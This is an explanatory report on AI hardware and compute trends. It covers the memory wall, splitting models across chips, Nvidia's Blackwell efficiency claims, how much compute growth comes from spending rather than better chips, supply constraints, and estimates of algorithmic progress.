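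Reading a prompt is much less wasteful than writing an answer, because the chip processes all of the prompt's tokens at once. Many operators now use separate chips for the two tasks, which adds network traffic. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) puts the cache for an 8,192-token prompt at roughly 500 megabytes for DeepSeek R1, another large Chinese model, and all of it has to cross the network before the answer can start.

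### The memory wall

Engineers call the growing gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the memory wall. Amir Gholami and colleagues measured it in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). Every two years over a twenty-year period, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware grew 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 110-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold.

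Memory has nearly kept pace since 2022. The bandwidths below come from GMI Cloud, which rents out AI chips, and from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), which reports a 2.8-fold increase for Rubin.

| | H100 (2022) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 2,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
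| Operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy | 600 | 625 | 780 |

Memory bandwidth grew about 2.6-fold every two years, and 8-bit arithmetic grew about threefold. Arithmetic at 16 bits only quadrupled in four years, so memory bandwidth outpaced it. But by 2022, chips could already do arithmetic so much faster than memory could supply data that keeping the ratio steady still leaves most of the arithmetic circuits idle when a model generates text for a few users. The delay in fetching a single number has not improved, and Ibarra and colleagues doubt that Rubin shortens it.

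The extra bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Advanced packaging puts these stacks next to the processor on a shared base, where thousands of fine wires connect them, far more than would fit between separate packages on a circuit board. The additional wires carry more data at once, and because they are shorter, they use less energy per bit.

A more radical remedy is to keep the weights on the processor itself. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory that delivers 21,000 trillion bytes per second, about 2,600 times the bandwidth of a B200. But GLM-5's weights take up at least 370 gigabytes at 4 bits, so a single wafer could hold less than an eighth of them.

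### Splitting one model over many chips

A model of that size doesn't fit in one Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory either. Developers have four main ways to divide the work among chips. One of them, expert parallelism, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips must exchange |
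| --- | --- | --- |
| Data parallelism | a copy of the model, working on its own share of the data | in training, the proposed changes to every weight, at each step; in inference, almost nothing |
| Tensor parallelism | a slice of every weight matrix | partial results, up to twice per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | a group of consecutive layers | the output of each group, which goes to the next chip |
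| Expert parallelism | some of the experts in each layer | the tokens, which go to the right experts and back |

Developers usually combine several methods. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a test that trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 128 H100s. The test used four copies of the model, divided the layers of each copy into eight groups, and split every layer in a group across the same four chips (4 × 8 × 4 = 128). Each server had eight closely linked chips, so each layer could have been split eight ways, but each chip would then have had smaller matrices and a lower arithmetic intensity.

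Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from extra cores, also applies here. If the part of a program that takes a fraction p of the running time becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. In an example Jensen Huang gave the podcaster Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*), calculation takes half the time, so making it a million times faster only doubles the program's speed.

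Results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, show how close large training runs come to this limit. In one round, Nvidia trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to a set quality in 18.79 minutes on 2,560 Blackwell chips and in 10 minutes on 5,120, so doubling the chips made training 1.88 times as fast. Fitting Amdahl's law to those two results gives about 1.2 minutes of training time that adding chips could not remove, and predicts a total of 6.7 minutes on 8,192 chips. When Nvidia used 8,192 chips in a later round, training took 7.07 minutes, slightly longer than predicted, perhaps because communication also grows with the number of chips.

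Scaling is easier if developers enlarge the task along with the cluster. In Patel and Nishball's figures for Llama 3 405B, H100s ran at about 54% of their 16-bit peak whether there were 576 of them or 2,304. Meta's actual training run, on 16,000 H100s, reached 41%.

### Faster links

Inside a server, Nvidia's chips communicate through a link called NVLink, which on Blackwell carries 900 billion bytes per second in each direction per chip. The ordinary network between servers carries 50 to 100 billion. NVLink joined eight chips in Hopper servers and joins 72 in the NVL72 rack, which Nvidia introduced with Blackwell.

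For mixture-of-experts models, better links between chips can partly make up for slow memory. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts per layer and sends each token to eight of them. Each chip holds 32 experts per layer when the model is split across eight chips, and four when it is split across 64. If all 64 chips pool their users' tokens, each expert processes eight times as many tokens every time a chip reads that expert's weights. This raises the arithmetic intensity, and holding fewer experts leaves each chip more memory for key-value caches. But every layer then sends tokens back and forth among 64 chips, which works much better over NVLink than over the slower network.

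The advantage depends on having many requests in progress. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues compared the NVL72 with ordinary eight-chip servers that used the same generation of chip. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as much text as a chip in the ordinary servers. At 130, the rack had almost no advantage, because so few requests were in progress that even the slower network had spare capacity.

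According to Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, NVLink's switches can also take over some of the arithmetic from the GPUs while the data is in transit, which helps when many chips have to add up partial results.

The rack uses copper wires, which at these speeds carry a signal only a metre or two. Optical links convert the signal to light and can connect racks across a data centre, but the conversion uses energy. Engineers are therefore moving the optical parts closer to the chips so that the electrical signal travels a shorter distance. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Jensen Huang* (April 2026), that Nvidia had spent several years working with TSMC to build up suppliers for this technology.

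Large racks also fail in new ways. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the NVL72, partly because its software was immature and its copper connections were unreliable.

### Is Blackwell really 50 times as efficient?

In the same interview, Huang said that Moore's law now delivers an improvement of about 25% a year. By contrast, he said, Blackwell turned out to be 50 times as energy-efficient as Hopper, up from the 35 times he had announced. He credited the joint design of processors, network, software libraries and algorithms. In October 2026 he went further, saying in Berlin that Moore's law had basically run its course, according to 每日经济新闻's *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026).

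Huang sells these systems, and he seems to have mixed up the figures. On its product page for the first NVL72, Nvidia promises 30 times the inference speed of the H100 and 25 times the energy efficiency. The other two numbers appear in Eassa's February 2026 post on the company blog, *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*. For fast responses, the post gives a gain of up to 50 times in output per megawatt and a reduction of up to 35 times in cost per token.

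The data come from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark. Nvidia supplied the machines and its engineers helped tune the software, so the test isn't fully independent. But SemiAnalysis criticised the original 30-fold claim in 2024 for comparing Hopper at its worst with Blackwell under reasonable conditions, and its own results now exceed that claim. Running DeepSeek R1 at 116 tokens per second per user, a GB300 in an NVL72 produced up to 100 times as much text as an H100 when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit. When both used 8-bit numbers, the gain was up to 65-fold.

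Output per watt rises less than output per chip, because each chip in the first NVL72 draws 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100. A 100-fold gain per chip is therefore a gain of about 58-fold per watt, roughly what Huang claimed.

Results for intermediate systems help explain where the gain comes from. The table compares these systems at 94 to 97 tokens per second per user, all running DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit numbers. The data come from two SemiAnalysis comparisons, one of the B200 with the H100 and one of the GB300 with the H200.

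| System | Tokens per second per chip | Gain over the previous row | Main hardware change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 154 | | |
| H200 | 779 | 5.1-fold | more and faster memory, same arithmetic speed |
| B200 | 1,429 | 1.8-fold | twice as many pieces of silicon, 1.7 times the memory bandwidth |
| GB300 NVL72 | 5,667 | 4.0-fold | 72 chips on NVLink, and a somewhat faster chip |

The largest step, fivefold, was from the H100 to the H200, both Hopper chips. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion weights need about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes, so the model has to spread over two servers and use the slow network, whereas eight H200s have more than enough memory. This probably explains much of the gap, though differences in software may contribute. The GB300 is only 7.3 times as fast per chip as the H200. Its gain over Hopper would probably also be much smaller on a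 model that fits on one H100 server.

Better transistors account for only about 1.2-fold of the total gain between the H100 and the B200 in Dally's breakdown. Using shorter numbers contributes more. On the B200, SemiAnalysis measured 2.2 to 3.8 times as much output with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, although the rest of the software setup may have differed too. Eassa reports that new software alone made the GB200 up to five times as fast at quick responses within four months. These gains overlap, so multiplying them would count some twice, but they support Huang's point that most of the improvement came from outside the transistor.

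The advantage shrinks when users accept slower answers. SemiAnalysis found that a GB300, again with 8-bit numbers, produced 12 times as much as an H100 at 45 tokens per second and 25 times as much at 71. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* shows the same pattern in cost, with the GB200 producing 7 times as much per dollar as the H100 at 54 tokens per second and 20 times as much at 100. The advantage grows with speed in large part because the H100's own output falls by almost four-fifths between 45 and 97 tokens per second.

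Newer models also show smaller gains. Using InferenceX results, Nvidia reports up to 25 times Hopper's performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20 times on GLM-5.1 and 10 times on Kimi K2.6. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4 Pro on recordings of real coding sessions, which involve much longer prompts. SemiAnalysis, which created that test, could not confirm the ratio at the speeds it listed because its own comparison had no H200 results at those speeds. A separate test by Artificial Analysis counts how many coding agents a system can run at an acceptable speed. TechDefused reports that the GB300 ran up to 20 times as many per megawatt as the H200.

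Training gains far less. Nvidia reports that the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B a little over four times as fast as the same number of Hopper chips. Training already has a high arithmetic intensity, so better links and memory free up less idle capacity. If a GB300 draws at least as much power as a GB200, the gain per watt is roughly 2.4-fold, or about 34% a year over the three years from the H100 to the GB300. That is not far above the 25% a year that Huang attributes to Moore's law, even though it includes the gain from shorter number formats.

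Rubin's first results also depend heavily on which system it is compared with. The cloud company CoreWeave measured ten times as much output per megawatt from Rubin as from the GB200 at about 150 tokens per second per user, but its GB200 results were from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Rubin data, which they had not verified, with a GB300 running software from July 2026. In that comparison, Rubin was about twice as efficient up to 100 tokens per second, four times as efficient around 200, and 5.4 times as efficient at 300, a speed the GB300 could barely reach. Nvidia has since measured a gain of up to 30-fold over the GB300 on the recorded coding sessions and submitted the result to SemiAnalysis for review.

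## How much of the growth in AI computing is bought rather than invented?

Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, and more computing per dollar accounts for the rest. For the AI industry's total computing power, the split is closer to even. If training budgets stopped rising, the compute in the largest training runs would double about every two years, as transistor counts did under Moore's law, instead of every five months.

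### Training compute since 2012

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) studied many more models and found slower growth of about 4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI later raised this estimate to 4- to 5-fold. On its dashboard in November 2026, it estimated that compute for leading language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of 4- to 6-fold.

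The trend is less certain after early 2025, because the leading companies publish little about their newest models. The largest known training run is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing 5-fold a year, it would have passed 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. Either growth has slowed, or outsiders can no longer estimate the largest runs.

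### Dividing the growth

According to the dashboard, the cost of a leading training run grows 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar therefore buys 5 / 3.5, or about 1.43, times as much computation as it did the year before. The two factors multiply, so their shares of the growth come from logarithms:

share due to spending = log 3.5 / log 5 = 78%

That leaves 22% for better value per dollar. The cost figure is the weaker of the two inputs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, that would reduce the share due to spending to 59%.

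Epoch AI's estimates for individual models offer a rough check. Costs are in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $40 million | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | 1.0 × 10^18 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold and its cost grew 250-fold. These annual rates, 4.2-fold and 2.9-fold, are both slower than the dashboard's, but computation per dollar still grew 1.44-fold a year. Spending supplied 75% of the growth, or 70% to 80% allowing for rounding in the costs. "About three-quarters" therefore seems a safe estimate for the years since 2020.

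This calculation puts several things under the heading of spending or value that don't quite belong there:

- **Training time.** A run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much, so longer runs count as spending. Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold). Their shares are 27%, 41% and 33%. Faster chips get a slightly larger share than 22%, but this method ignores what the chips cost.
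- **Utilisation.** Developers have learned to keep their chips busier, by about 1.1-fold a year in a sample of 22 models. The calculation counts this as better value, although it comes from engineering rather than from the chips.
- **Ownership.** The costs charge each run only for the part of the hardware's life that it uses up. Building the hardware takes far more money at the start, such as $35 billion for one Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses. Companies with their own chips may also pay less. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4 but cost an estimated $30 million.
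- **Prices.** Value per dollar falls when a shortage lets suppliers charge more, even if the chips are better.

Across the whole industry, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Chips' performance per dollar rose 49% a year, so spending on them must have grown about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68). This agrees with the investment budgets of the largest cloud companies, which grew about 70% a year according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). On a log scale, spending accounted for 56% of the growth in computing power and better chips for 44%.

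Leading developers could expand faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and its supply had grown about fourfold a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow little faster than the industry.

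Longer training runs will also stop helping. A developer with a fixed deadline can start training now or wait for better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run from time S to time T achieves a result proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S), which is highest when the run lasts 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is the natural logarithm of 3 × 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 8.6 months. The length of leading runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and, on current trends, will reach 8.6 months around 2027, give or take two years. If runs then stopped getting longer, growth in compute would slow from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

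### How much money is there?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They plan to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The research firm TrendForce expects investment by nine companies to grow 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Such forecasts have usually been too low. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that analysts have raised their first estimates for 2027 by an average of 183% across five companies, compared with the usual 33%.

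The companies can't pay for much more growth out of their current earnings. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year to a combined $62 billion at Fitzgerald's four companies. They will have to fund further increases through higher revenue, borrowing or leases.

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have commitments of more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count described in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Some payments stretch over 30 years and some have nothing to do with data centres, so the total is not a yearly data-centre budget. The commitments still make a sudden stop in spending less likely. Most of Oracle's leases, for example,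 begin between its 2027 and 2029 financial years and run for 15 to 19 years, according to Channel NewsAsia's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*.

Some of the extra money goes to higher prices rather than more computing. When Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by about $10 billion in the spring, Mark Zuckerberg attributed most of the increase to more expensive components, especially memory (InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026)). Hourly GPU rental prices also rose about 30% in early 2026.

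### Can suppliers keep up?

In his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that no shortage in the chip supply chain lasts more than two or three years. He argued that a manufacturer who can build one machine can build many, as long as customers clearly want them. His example was CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors together with memory. It had been a serious bottleneck until the industry doubled capacity several times, and Huang thought supply was now fairly good. But six months later, Wei told investors that CoWoS capacity was still short, even though TSMC expanded it greatly every year.

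Patel asked how Nvidia could keep doubling when AI already took most of TSMC's N3 output. SemiAnalysis puts AI's share at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). That increases AI's share about 1.4 times, largely by displacing smartphone chips. Taking the remaining 14% would give AI only 16% more, so growth after 2027 has to come from new factories and newer processes. TSMC has nearly 20 factory projects under way and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). SemiAnalysis still expects TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two years.

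Memory supply may take longer to catch up with demand. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia with high-bandwidth memory, warns that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company benefits when customers believe this, and it has already sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts. Independent estimates also put supply at only about 60% of demand for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*). Investors, however, fear oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). A glut would end the shortage, but if it came from falling demand, it wouldn't mean faster growth in computing.

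Huang makes an exception for electricity, whose supply he says takes a long time to expand. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI finds that training runs need more power mainly because developers use more chips, so electricity becomes a tighter limit as spending grows. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, each year's new chips need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 has to be under construction by the end of 2026.

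Huang is probably right that manufacturers can remove most of these shortages in time, though he sells the chips and so has an interest in saying so. But two or three years is a long delay when sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow 6-fold in two years and 16-fold in three. Doubling output in that time would solve the problem Huang describes but leave a supplier far behind the growth in sales.

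### Growth to 2030

Epoch AI's dashboard describes the trends in compute, cost and power as set to continue through 2030, but Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* calls the growth in compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

The arithmetic supports the second view. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, a single training run in mid-2030 would cost about $260 billion, more than a third of what Fitzgerald's four companies plan to invest in all of 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the industry's compute, the industry's investment would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep their compute growing 4-fold, even with chips improving by 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks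 such growth would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

AI computing power would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. With a fixed budget, a developer's training compute would still grow 1.43-fold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power would grow faster than that at first, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. The table shows the stock as a multiple of its level at the end of 2026, assuming that sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year until then and that nobody retires old chips.

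| End of year | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold | Flat spending, chips improve 49% a year | Flat spending, no better chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 2028 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 16 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 2030 | 39 | 8.2 | 3.4 |

Retiring old chips would change these figures only slightly. Google expects its servers to last six years, so chips from 2024 and earlier, about 16% of the 2026 stock, would be gone by the end of 2030. The 49% is a bigger uncertainty, because flat sales would leave less money for research on new chips. For a few years, though, the end of the shortages could lower prices, giving buyers more computing for the same money.

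## How fast do software and algorithms improve?

The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance falls by a factor of about three to six each year, according to the main published estimates. Chips improve much more slowly. But the estimates are very uncertain, and much of the measured gain comes from better data and larger training runs rather than from new algorithms. Ordinary software improves less regularly. Programmers can sometimes make a program tens of thousands of times faster by rewriting it, but a gain like that is available only once per program.

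### One calculation, 60,000 times faster

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020) that once transistors stopped shrinking, further gains in computing performance would have to come from software, algorithms and chip design. Their main example is multiplying two large matrices. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting a four-line Python program in C made it 47 times faster, and tailoring it to the processor made it 62,806 times faster than the original.

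A coauthor of the paper teaches a similar exercise at MIT, with slightly different timings. The table uses running times from Schardl (2023). Both matrices have 4,096 rows and columns, so every version performs the same 137 billion arithmetic operations (2 × 4,096³).

| Version | Running time in seconds | Gain over the previous version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8-fold |
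| C | 1,156 | 2.1-fold |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5-fold |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 | 3.3-fold |
| Work shared among the cores | 3.0 | 18-fold |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.3 | 2.3-fold |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9-fold |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8-fold |

Python is slow because it interprets each instruction as the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program into machine code beforehand. Changing the order of the loops lets the processor read adjacent numbers in memory. Dividing the matrices into blocks keeps the numbers in fast on-chip memory while the processor reuses them. A vector instruction performs the same operation on several numbers at once.

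The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first and runs at 42% of the processor's peak speed, so even perfect code could be only 2.4 times faster. FastCode (2024) shows that Intel's own mathematical library does the same task in 0.41 seconds. Anyone who already uses that library therefore has almost nothing to gain from the rewriting. Leiserson and colleagues expected such gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

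A better algorithm can speed up a program further because it reduces the number of operations. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of 113 families of algorithms, each solving one kind of problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously. For moderately large problems, 30% to 43% of the families had improved at least as much as hardware.

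Better algorithms often save more on larger problems. Suppose an old method takes n² steps for n items and a new one takes n × log₂ n. The new method needs about a hundredth as many steps for a thousand items, and about a fifty-thousandth as many for a million. Any measure of how much better the new algorithm is must therefore specify the size of the problem, and the same difficulty arises with AI.

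### Holding performance fixed

Computer scientists can often work out how many steps a sorting algorithm needs, but for neural networks they have to measure the training compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A training run of 10^25 FLOP then achieves what would once have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers call the larger figure the run's effective compute.

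Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early estimate in 2020. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the present boom in AI. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. The method is simple, but it measures progress on a task that was already easy by the end of the period.

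For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and data. The error, called loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. A common version of the law is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to results from real models. To include progress over time, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially:

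L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a base year. Each year, better methods make a model perform as if it had e^g times as many weights and e^h times as much data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g + h) a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 200 results on two standard collections of text, from models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The widely quoted rate of "3x a year" comes from this estimate. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

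The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year. But the developers with the best methods may also train the largest models, and the fit can then attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the resulting bias could go in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's article, calls this a potentially devastating objection. The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs.

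### Two curves with different slopes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that second assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find the innovations behind the total gain of about 22,000-fold that the 2024 estimate implied. They trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

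Most components each saved less than half of the compute. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the components combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement because their benefits overlapped. Including estimates from other research for better data (3-fold), mixture-of-experts models (2-fold) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6-fold) raised the total to 76-fold, leaving a factor of about 290 still to explain.

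Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models at different scales. Before 2017, the best language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. The Transformer, introduced that year, can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results:

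LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Early Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 / C^0.089

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can avoid. On logarithmic scales, both curves are straight lines, but the Transformer's is steeper. To compare them, we can calculate the Transformer's loss for a given amount of compute and then solve the first equation for the compute an LSTM would need to match it.

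| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP | 14-fold |
| 10^18 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 62-fold |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 280-fold |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,300-fold |

No single multiplier can describe this change. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2017, when they used 10^18 FLOP, and then only added computing until they reached 10^22 FLOP in 2023, their algorithmic efficiency would have risen 21-fold relative to LSTMs, or about 65% a year, but not at all relative to the 2017 Transformer. In a formula where efficiency depends only on the date, the gain over LSTMs would appear as steady algorithmic progress.

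The second large change that depends on scale was a correction to how developers divided their compute between bigger models and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. In 2022 the DeepMind study that introduced the model Chinchilla found that model size and training data should grow about equally. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction saves almost no compute at 10^20 FLOP. It reduces the compute needed about 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023, and about 7-fold at 10^23 FLOP.

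At the 2023 level of compute, the switch to Transformers contributed a 352-fold gain under Kaplan's rule, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total on a log scale. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that comes from doubling every two years.

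These totals are much less certain than the difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on eight older Nvidia chips over three days. Their LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the results for 2023 rely on extending the curve by about five powers of ten. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10^16 FLOP, the total would be 485-fold; if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total in either case. LSTMs might also scale better than the experiments suggest, because researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers but hardly any time tuning large LSTMs.

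Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models as constant, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One put the gain at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP, and the other put it at 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. Forethought reports that the same figures give only a 155-fold gain when compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain still comes from the switch to Transformers. A developer who could not buy more compute would therefore have seen much slower progress than the usual estimates suggest.

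Scale dependence also makes new methods harder to judge. A small experiment can miss an improvement that would be large in a full training run. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

It also affects proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. The draft treaty on superintelligence assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, which is one reason it would restrict research as well as computing. If much of that fall depends on larger runs, a cap would stay effective for longer. Forethought warns that governments that let training runs grow but try to slow down research will probably fail to slow it, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice.

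### From prediction error to benchmarks

Predicting text well is only a means to writing code or answering questions, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured efficiency by how well models do on tests. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. Their statistical method also estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

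They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods, including the data. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained the models in each generation in the same way. The slope averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would need e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, times as much compute to match a year's improvement in b, so algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

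Much of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k from Llama 2 models alone gives 4-fold progress a year, with a 95% interval from 1-fold (no progress) to 10-fold. Using Llama 3.1 instead gives 20-fold, with an interval from 7-fold to 50-fold. When extra compute seems to help less, the calculation attributes more of the improvement to better methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

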